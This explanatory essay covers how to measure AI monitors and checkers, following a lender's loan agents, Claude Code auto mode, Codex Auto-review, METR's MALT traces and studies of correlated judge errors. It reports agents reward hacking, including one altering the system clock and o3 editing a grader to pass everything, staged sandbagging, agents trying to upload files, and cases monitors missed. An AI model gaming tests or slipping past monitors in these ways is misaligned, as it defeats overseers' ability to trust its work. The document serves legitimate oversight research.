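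A small, cheap model now reads the application and the proposed payment. It answers only yes or no and has instructions to flag anything doubtful. The two account numbers differ, so it flags the payment. It passes on the application, the payment request and the flag, without an explanation.

A stronger model reads the same material, to which code has added the source of the account number. The applicant mentioned only one account, so the model holds the payment and tells the agent to use only an account that the applicant has confirmed. It also sends a staff member both account numbers, the source of the old one and a short reason for the hold.

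The staff member calls the applicant to get the correct number, enters it in the file as confirmed, and releases the payment. The record includes the reason for the hold and the staff member's decision, so the lender can later see whether its checks were right.

The stronger model could easily have got this wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Here, the applicant had approved the loan and once used the old account. A monitor might treat either fact as permission.

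To see the effect on cost, suppose the lender makes 1,000 payments a day, ten of them faulty. The filter flags nine of the faulty payments and 79 of the 990 sound ones. The stronger model forwards eight of those nine and four of the 79.

| Check | Payments it reads | Payments it passes on | Faulty payments it clears | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter, $0.002 each | 1,000 | 88 | 1 | $2.00 |
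| Stronger model, $0.10 each | 88 | 12 | 1 | $8.80 |
| Person, $8 each | 12 | None | 0, if the person makes no mistakes | $96.00 |

The whole arrangement costs about $107 a day and stops eight of the ten faulty payments. Having a person check every payment would cost $8,000. Using the stronger model on every payment would cost $100 before any staff time and would delay all 1,000 payments instead of 88. The filter avoids most of that cost and delay, but the faulty payment it clears is not checked again. The filter should therefore flag even mildly suspicious payments and leave the stronger model to clear the false alarms.

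### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Auto mode uses this combination of a quick filter and a slower check. The filter gives a one-word verdict on each action it receives. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons about it before deciding. Since only the final instruction differs, the system can reuse nearly all of the work it did to process the text, which keeps the extra cost low. Anthropic published these results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor:

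| Test | Quick filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real unauthorised actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. That may be acceptable for a coding agent whose users would otherwise turn off all approval, but a lender might prefer more false alarms on payments to more misses. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

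In a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The commands were different from those in the earlier tests, so this result does not show that the monitor had improved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

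Blocks interrupted work in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer. The monitor uses a few extra tokens per tool call, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them in August. Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the monitor gives the delay in seconds.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files and networks it can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when Codex needs to go beyond those limits, it requests approval from a separate agent, which approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the user. The reviewing agent cannot loosen the sandbox's standing limits, which ordinary software enforces. Actions inside the sandbox need no review, so how much gets reviewed depends on where the company sets the sandbox's limits.

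OpenAI compared Auto-review with users' decisions on a sample of internal work from March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that roughly 8% of actions reached the reviewing agent. If the users were right to approve the requests, Auto-review's false-alarm rate was 0.9% per request.

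A high approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions an agent misses, since an agent that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI tests for misses separately, using existing and synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of the effect. Trajectory Labs hid harmful instructions in material that coding agents would read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of that drop, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But even without extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test could hardly show whether auto mode's monitor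 helped.

### Reading traces at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI also has a monitor that reads its internal coding agents' traces after they have acted. The company reported in 2026 that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local set-ups. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. People received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Among other things, the monitor found agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet.

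Coverage is the easiest of these figures to publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about monitoring agents after they have acted. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic traces of harmful behaviour. Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged these traces but not how many reached a person, which can be fewer because later filters can discard a flagged trace. In the lender's example, this would be like reporting that the filter flagged nine faulty payments without reporting that only eight reached the staff.

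OpenAI said its monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's monitoring was overall, and it knew of no other company that had published anything about such monitoring.

GovAI recommends that companies publish their coverage for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share of those that the person escalates, and the time from attack to detection. The synthetic attacks need to resemble real ones. Anthropic has since proposed public measures of AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including one of how well companies oversee their agents' actions, and has given a snapshot of its own.

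A lender can multiply the same kinds of figures for its own system. If monitoring covers 95% of faulty payments, 80% of those reach staff in time, and staff stop 90% of those, the lender stops about 68% of its faulty payments.

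## Measuring how many failures a checker catches

To get figures like these, a lender has to run its checker on loan files whose faults it already knows. Everyday records aren't enough because a faulty file that the checker missed looks the same in them as a sound one. Staff can use those records only to sort the checker's flags into real faults and false alarms.

### Building the test set

The test starts with traces from the lender's own system, preferably a random sample. If staff collect only the files that customers complained about, the test will mostly contain faults that customers could see.

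METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built MALT, a collection of 10,919 traces of agents working on software and research tasks. To find agents that had cheated, its staff looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and had models help sort the traces. This finds examples quickly, but it could have missed agents that cheated without an unusual score or a suspicious word. METR therefore warns against treating the share of bad traces in MALT as a base rate. A checker's miss rate measured on such a collection may also be too low, because the checker would probably miss many of the same cases that the search missed.

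The lender's staff should then label each trace, recording for every fault what is wrong, which agent introduced it and at which step. They need the payslip and the application form to do this.

Natural faults are scarce. At a base rate of 2%, staff would have to label about 5,000 random files to find 100 faults, and at 0.1% they would need 100,000 files. Testing on fewer faults gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a checker catches 16 of 20 faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

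Testers therefore plant faults as well. The lender might take a correct file, replace the applicant's monthly income with the yearly figure, and rerun every later step so that the ratio and the letter follow from the wrong income. Without the rerun, the letter would contradict the altered figure, and the checker could catch the fault through a mismatch that a real misreading wouldn't produce.

The lender should tune its checker on one part of the collection and keep the rest for a final measurement. If staff rewrite the checker's prompt after every miss on the same 100 files, the checker will catch those faults and perhaps few others. Holding back whole employers or whole kinds of fault is safer than splitting the files at random, because payslips from one employer look alike. METR released the 7,179 traces from tasks that were already public and held back the other 3,740, partly to keep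 them out of future models' training data.

The files must not reveal the answer either, for example through a file name or an odd timestamp. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly asks that the tasks and scoring in AI evaluations in general resist gaming by the models being tested.

The lender should report misses and false alarms separately, because a useless checker can have high overall accuracy. If 2% of files are faulty, a program that approves everything is 98% accurate. A checker that catches 80% of the faulty files and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones is far more useful, even though it is only 94.7% accurate.

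The report should also state whether the lender counted whole traces or chunks of them. METR's monitors, for example, read long traces in chunks. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of chunks, independently of one another, it will flag almost 10% of sound traces that have ten chunks each. The report should count refusals separately. When a model declines to read a trace, the trace goes unchecked, so leaving it out makes the miss rate look lower than it is.

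### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults can be too easy to catch. MALT contains 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by cheating the test instead of doing the task. METR's staff found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability or deliberately works badly, so they created some by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, stall or refuse on a pretext, without letting this show in its code or answers.

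The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have made detection trivial. METR had another model edit such passages, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It put all the traces, including natural ones, through the same process so that the editing would not become a clue. But a model that says it wants to sabotage a task is still easy to catch. METR calls many of the prompted examples obvious and does not consider good results on MALT sufficient evidence that a monitor can detect real risks.

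Hiding the written reasoning from the monitors made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. It made little difference for reward hacking, which is usually visible in the code, although METR had few cases for that comparison. The monitors therefore caught some of the sandbagging only because the model wrote down what it was doing.

Planted faults can also be harder to catch than natural ones. A confused agent often leaves signs, such as a failed tool call or a repeated search, but a tester can change one digit in a correct file without leaving any. Some planted faults don't matter. If a tester changes an applicant's middle initial and the checker doesn't flag it, the test counts a miss that the lender may not care about.

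The lender should keep the results for planted and natural faults separate. If a checker catches 90% of planted faults and 60% of natural ones, the 60% figure is usually the better guide to everyday work, even though it comes from fewer cases. Staff should then make the planted faults more like the natural ones the checker missed.

### Mistakes in the labels

A checker that agrees with human labels can still be wrong, because people make mistakes. METR presumed that 8,229 of its traces were sound without reviewing each one, and estimated that about 6% of those labels were wrong. On 1,000 such traces, a perfect checker would flag the 60 or so with a hidden fault, and those correct flags would be counted as false alarms, giving a false-alarm rate of about 6%. METR avoided this error by measuring its monitors only on the 2,690 traces that people had reviewed.

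Mistakes that people and the checker share are harder to notice. If the lender's staff label files from the draft letter alone, they will miss the misread payslip, and so will a checker that sees only the letter. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, staff and the checker both miss the same 30 and catch the other 70. Measured against the staff's labels, the checker's miss rate is 0%, but its true miss rate is 30%.

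People and models can also apply the same definition differently. When OpenAI looked for flaws in a coding benchmark, people named tests that check too little as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's agents did so for 4.1%. The difference alone doesn't show which figure was more accurate. What counts as cheating can also be ambiguous. MALT's labels include attempts to cheat whether or not they worked, so a checker that flagged only successful cheating would score badly on it.

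Labels are more reliable when staff can check them against a fact, such as the gross pay printed on a payslip. For questions of judgement, such as whether a letter is fair, two people should label the same files independently. If they agree on 85% of files, a checker that agrees with one of them on 90% may only be reproducing that person's labelling habits.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the lender runs 10,000 files through a checker that catches 80% of faulty files and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If 2% of the files are faulty, the checker catches 160 of the 200 faulty files and raises 490 false alarms among the 9,800 sound ones, so about one in four flagged files is faulty. If only 0.1% of the files are faulty, it catches eight of the ten faulty files and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one in fifty flagged files is faulty.

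With a base rate b, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate a, the share of flags that are right is

b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)a).

When faults are rare, raising the catch rate only slightly increases the share of flags that are correct. If 2% of the items checked are faulty and the false-alarm rate is 5%, raising the catch rate from 80% to 98% increases this share from 25% to 29%. Keeping the catch rate at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% increases it to 62%.

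Both base rates in the example are realistic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, AI judges read 8,600 transcripts of coding agents. They found severe misbehaviour in just under 2% of sessions from a public collection, SWE-chat, but in at most 0.1% of sessions from the research organisation Transluce's own traffic. The same checker could therefore be helpful at one company and raise mostly false alarms at another. The judges may also have made errors, and a few false alarms would greatly change a rate as low as 0.1%.

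Showing that a checker rarely raises false alarms takes many fault-free files. If 0.1% of files are faulty, a checker that catches 80% of faults needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half its flags to be right. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require the checker to read about 3,700 fault-free files without flagging any. MALT's 1,014 reviewed fault-free traces would be too few.

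### Moving the threshold

Many checkers give each file a score, and the lender decides how high a score must be to count as a flag. Lowering this threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms. For a checker that scores the same 10,000 files from 0 to 10, at a base rate of 2%, the results might look like this:

| Lowest score that counts as a flag | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
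|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 | 10 | 1,960 | 9% |
| 6 | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 67% |

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose staff spend $8 on each flag. If a missed fault costs $200, a threshold of 6 is cheapest at $13,200 in total, compared with $19,200 for 3 and about $21,200 for 9. If a missed fault costs $20,000, as a misdirected payment might, a threshold of 3 is by far the cheapest, even though more than nine in ten flags are wrong. A lender can use a low threshold for payments and a higher one for the wording of letters.

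The cheapest threshold may produce more flags than staff have time to review. METR measured its monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate because its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. In this example, a lender with time for 300 reviews couldn't use a threshold of 6, because it produces 650 flags.

Researchers often summarise a checker's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker gets 1. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Even with scores this high, the lender still needs to know the miss rate at a threshold that flags no more traces than its staff can review.

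Some checkers also offer little choice of threshold. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If a checker scores a faulty file 0, the lender can catch that file only by flagging every file.

### One set of traces, two rounds of tests

In METR's original results, from October 2025, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-5 did best overall. METR suspects the Claude models did rather poorly because it used one prompt for all the models and didn't refine it. The results are also imprecise because there were few natural cases. Even if the test included all 103 cases of reward hacking, the plausible range around 87% would be about 79% to 92%.

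Making the reasoning harder to read hardly changed the monitors' results. METR tested versions of the traces in which the reasoning was shorter, vaguer, in several languages or full of digressions.

But some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent was asked to make a program run faster. Instead, it altered the computer's clock so that the scoring program would record a thousandth of the real time, and described this in a comment as a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the trace a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

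A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in a pilot study, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* Their study was prompted by an investigation in which METR had relied on AI agents to read a huge number of traces. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the traces. Hall and Thompson suspected that both would have complied with a different prompt, but kept METR's so that the two studies would be comparable.

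At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the pilot, gives figures of about 98% and 71–81%.

It isn't clear that newer models explain the improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools attributes the 98% to GPT-5, which was already METR's best monitor when the top result was 87%. The two studies may have used different subsets of MALT, and with so few cases, chance could explain part of the difference. Sandbagging detection barely changed, and those cases were mostly staged, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would detect another model that hid its ability on its own initiative.

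In one case that all the models caught, OpenAI's o3 was building a system to solve programming problems. It found that the grader used the same software library as its own code, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. The purpose was explicit in its reasoning. But the models missed subtler cases, and a 98% catch rate on known examples doesn't measure how many subtle cases the labellers also missed.

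Hall and Thompson also added a dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for users in ordinary work. This is useful because MALT's traces come from test tasks, where an agent has a score to inflate. A lender's agents have no score to inflate on most jobs, and their failures are more likely to be things like deleting a document or sending a message nobody authorised.

The pilot found that trying harder to catch every real problem produces more false alarms to sift through. OpenTools puts the number at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so two in five flags are right. If a checker catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, that ratio implies that about 4% of all cases are faulty. A lender with a lower fault rate should therefore expect more false alarms per real catch.

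Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic supports this, with a qualification. If a checker flags a share f of all files, the base rate is

b = (f − a) / (1 − m − a).

In the lender's example, the checker flags 6.5% of files, which gives an estimated base rate of (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. Nobody has to work out which flags are right, but the false-alarm rate has to be accurate. If it is really 4%, the estimated base rate is 3.3%, and if it is 6%, the estimate is 0.7%. For faults as rare as one in a thousand, a small error in the false-alarm rate could be larger than the base rate.

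The method is safer for following changes over time. If the share of flagged files rises from 6.5% to 8% and nothing about the checker or the fault-free files has changed, the estimated base rate has doubled to 4%. Staff can also check the estimate by reading two random samples. They would expect to find about 32 real faults in a sample of 130 from the 650 flagged files, and about four in a sample of 1,000 from the 9,350 unflagged files. Four is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but without the second sample the lender would have no current evidence of misses.

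### Finding the agent and step responsible

When a checker flags a loan file, staff still need to know which agent caused the failure, and at which step, to know what to repair. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed automating it and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others generated by algorithms.

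Attribution is harder than detection partly because there are more possible answers. A loan file is either faulty or sound, but if five agents took 40 steps to produce it, a random guess is right about the agent 20% of the time and about the step 2.5%. The error may also have come from a different agent than the one whose output looks wrong, as when the drafting agent uses an income figure that the payslip agent misread.

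Random guessing can be too weak a baseline for a tool that attributes failures to agents. Annotators attributed 79.0% of the failures in Zhu and colleagues' document-retrieval system to the orchestrator, so a tool for that system would have to do better than always naming the orchestrator.

Labeling the responsible step is also harder than labeling a file as faulty. One workable definition of the responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the job succeed. To test whether the payslip agent's step qualifies, the lender can go back to the checkpoint before it, enter the correct income and rerun the rest. Agents vary from run to run, so one success proves little. Testing each of 40 steps five times would take 200 reruns.

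A binary search needs fewer reruns. The lender restarts the job several times from its state after step 20. If most of these reruns succeed, the decisive error came later, and the lender next restarts from step 30. About six rounds, or 30 reruns, narrow the error down to one step. This works only when a single error spoils the job and later agents don't repair it. If a file contains both a misread income and an out-of-date debt, correcting either one alone may still leave the wrong decision, so no single step meets the definition of a decisive error.

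Qi and colleagues divide attribution methods into three families, based on data, constraints and causal inference. Rerunning a corrected step is a causal test. A constraint could be the earlier test of recorded income against the application form, and the first step to fail it would be the suspect. They also point out that how agents work together affects which failures anyone can attribute. If two of the lender's agents can write to the income field and the trace doesn't record which one did, no method can reliably tell which agent made an error there.

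Detection and attribution errors also compound. If a checker catches 80% of failures, names the right agent in 70% of those, and finds the right step in half of the cases where it names the right agent, it leads engineers to the right step for only 28% of all failures. A lender that plants its own faults can measure this share easily because it knows where it put them.

### Judging a developer's monitoring from outside

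All these measurements require traces and labels, which outsiders rarely get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models, including how it evaluated the monitors that read traces after the agents have acted.

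In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer can publish accurate figures and still give too favourable an impression if it keeps the most revealing failures private.

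Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge the company's account of its monitors, but not how the monitors perform on new cases. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

METR has had more access on other occasions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The reviewers of the August report did not have that level of access.

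Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this, although it covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than how the company monitors AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

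Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people talk about auditing and verifying AI companies as if the science were further along than it is. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying a whole company as safe. It applies less to a single monitor, because an outsider can test a claim such as "this monitor misses no more than 10% of these faults at a 1% false-alarm rate", if the outsider chooses the cases and the developer doesn't see them beforehand.

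A lender buying a checker can run this kind of test without special access. It should ask the vendor for the miss and false-alarm rates, the number of cases behind each, and the method used to find or plant the faults. It can then run the product on its own held-back files, including some with faults the vendor has never seen, and compare the results with the vendor's figures.

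## Combining several checkers

Suppose a lender tests a checker on its own files and finds that it misses 20% of the faulty ones. The lender can look for a better checker, or it can add a second one and hold any file that either rejects. If the second also misses 20%, and the two make their mistakes independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the faulty files. A third such checker would lower this to 0.8%.

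However, a file that fools one checker is often hard for the other too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that allows for this. If two checkers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of faults that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same files. With a correlation of 0.5, the lender's two checkers jointly miss 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. The lender might have expected the second checker to catch 80% of what the first one missed, but it catches only 40%.

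A weaker second checker adds even less. If it misses 40% of faults and the correlation is still 0.5, the pair misses 17.8%, only slightly fewer than the first checker misses alone.

The second checker also raises its own false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of fault-free files, independently, the pair rejects 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the pair rejects about 7.4%. Among 10,000 files of which 200 are faulty, adding the correlated second checker catches 16 more faulty files and raises about 230 more false alarms.

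### The case for many votes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) takes the optimistic view. "Six sigma" is a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job into small steps that each have one correct answer, then runs each step five times on cheap models from different companies. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "$5M" and "$5,000,000", and chooses from the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four runs at a time, up to a total of 13.

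If each run is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. For 13 runs, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 defects per million. But according to their appendix, these rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. They are predictions, not counts of mistakes. (For 13 runs the formula actually gives about one defect per million, so 3.4 is the target and not the result.)

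Patel and colleagues also give a bound for correlated errors, which treats a correlation of ρ as a chance ρ that all the runs succeed or fail together. They put the correlation between different model families at only 0.08, which is lower than other researchers have found. Even so, their bound allows an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million. That would be a large improvement on 5%, but it is more than a thousand times the target of 3.4 per million. They conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but by their own bound, guaranteeing the target with 13 runs would require a correlation below about 0.00005.

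Their results suggest that split votes are useful for deciding which steps staff should review. About 11% of steps had no clear winner after five runs. In one case, the agents split three to two on whether a security problem was critical, which prompted a person to review it. Split votes don't reveal cases in which every agent makes the same mistake, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting fails when no agent has the knowledge a task requires.

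### How independent the errors are

Engineers tested this assumption of independence long before language models. Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate programmers, and choose an output by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) compared 27 versions that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. Across a million test cases, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

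Language models make many of the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

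These percentages only cover questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't the correlation in the joint-miss formula. They still matter for checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any error they shared with the grader was marked correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong when the grader had made a mistake. A checker that is weaker than the worker will therefore tend to flag some of the worker's correct answers as errors.

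In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges graded written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Accurate models naturally resemble accurate judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and all nine judges still favoured models similar to themselves. So models are lenient not only towards their own work but also towards models that make similar mistakes. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

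Both studies used models that are now old. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of judges directly, with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges with an average error correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

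k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a builder needs labelled cases to know which judge is best. The judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

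Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, which would make the judges look more correlated than they are. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more checkers all miss the same fault. If three checkers each miss 20% of faults and every pair correlates at 0.5, all three could miss anywhere from 4% to 12% of faults. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured shared errors for 67 models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, about two and a half times the share that Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. Choosing among their answers therefore couldn't have got more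 than 94.8% right. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the models were answering problems, not checking answers. But the result suggests that a lender with several checkers should count the faults that all of them miss instead of estimating the number from pairwise correlations.

### Choosing a second checker

A common remedy is to take the second checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families. Each model judged whether simple claims were true, and the researchers used two methods to read its verdict from its internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose slightly, from 8.4% to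 8.9%.

The gain was so small because part of the joint miss rate in the formula is the product m₁m₂, which diversity does not reduce. Reducing the correlation between the lender's two checkers from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers their joint miss rate from 12% to 10.4%. Reducing each checker's miss rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.5, lowers the joint rate to 8.6%. A more accurate second checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

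Particular pairs of models also differ much more than families do. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair. A lender can test its own candidates by running them on the same 100 faulty files and counting the faults each one catches that the first checker missed. A candidate that catches 70 faults, including 15 that the first checker missed, adds more than one that catches 85, including only five that the first checker missed.

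Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labelled files. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The lender could ask its checkers whether an applicant's income figure covers one month, and separately whether it covers one year. The method gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

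Giving the checkers better evidence can help more than changing the models. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge short factual claims, some of which contained an altered number. When the models had no source to consult, their misses correlated at about 0.4, and all three accepted 20% of the altered claims. Given the source text, the same models accepted every true claim and none of the altered ones.

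This was close to a best case, because the source directly contradicted each altered number. Evidence also stopped the models from unanimously accepting false scientific claims, which they had done for 10 of 190, but their remaining misses were still correlated. However, having a source made the panel worse at catching false claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted about 1% of them without a source and 14% with one. Zhou and Lin conclude that a source helps with errors it can resolve, but not necessarily with errors in a claim's own logic.

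For the loan files, adding a second model that reads the payslip is better than adding one that reads only the draft. Ordinary code that compares the recorded income with the application form may be better still.

### Which vote should decide

A panel also needs a rule for turning its verdicts into a decision. Under any-reject, one rejection is enough to hold a file, so acceptance has to be unanimous. Under majority voting, two of three checkers decide. Under unanimous rejection, the lender holds a file only if all three reject it. ("Unanimity" by itself is ambiguous, since it can mean the first rule or the last.)

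The table shows results for three checkers that each miss 20% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound files. The correlated columns assume that all three succeed or fail together half the time, which produces a correlation of 0.5. They also assume that the checkers vote without seeing one another's verdicts, since agents that see other verdicts can conform to them.

| Rule | Misses if independent | False alarms if independent | Misses if correlated | False alarms if correlated |
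|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Any-reject | 0.8% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| Unanimous rejection | 48.8% | 0.01% | 34.4% | 2.5% |

The best rule depends on how much a missed fault costs. With the correlated figures, 200 faulty files out of 10,000, and $8 of staff time per flag, majority voting is cheapest if a missed fault costs $200. It comes to about $9,700, compared with $13,100 for any-reject and $13,200 for one checker. If a missed fault costs $20,000, any-reject is cheapest at about $425,000, compared with $612,000 for majority voting. These totals exclude the cost of running two more checkers.

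Majority voting does badly on subtle faults. Suppose each of three checkers independently has a 30% chance of noticing one. The chance that at least two notice it is about 22%, so the vote catches the fault less often than a single checker would. The chance that at least one notices it is about 66%.

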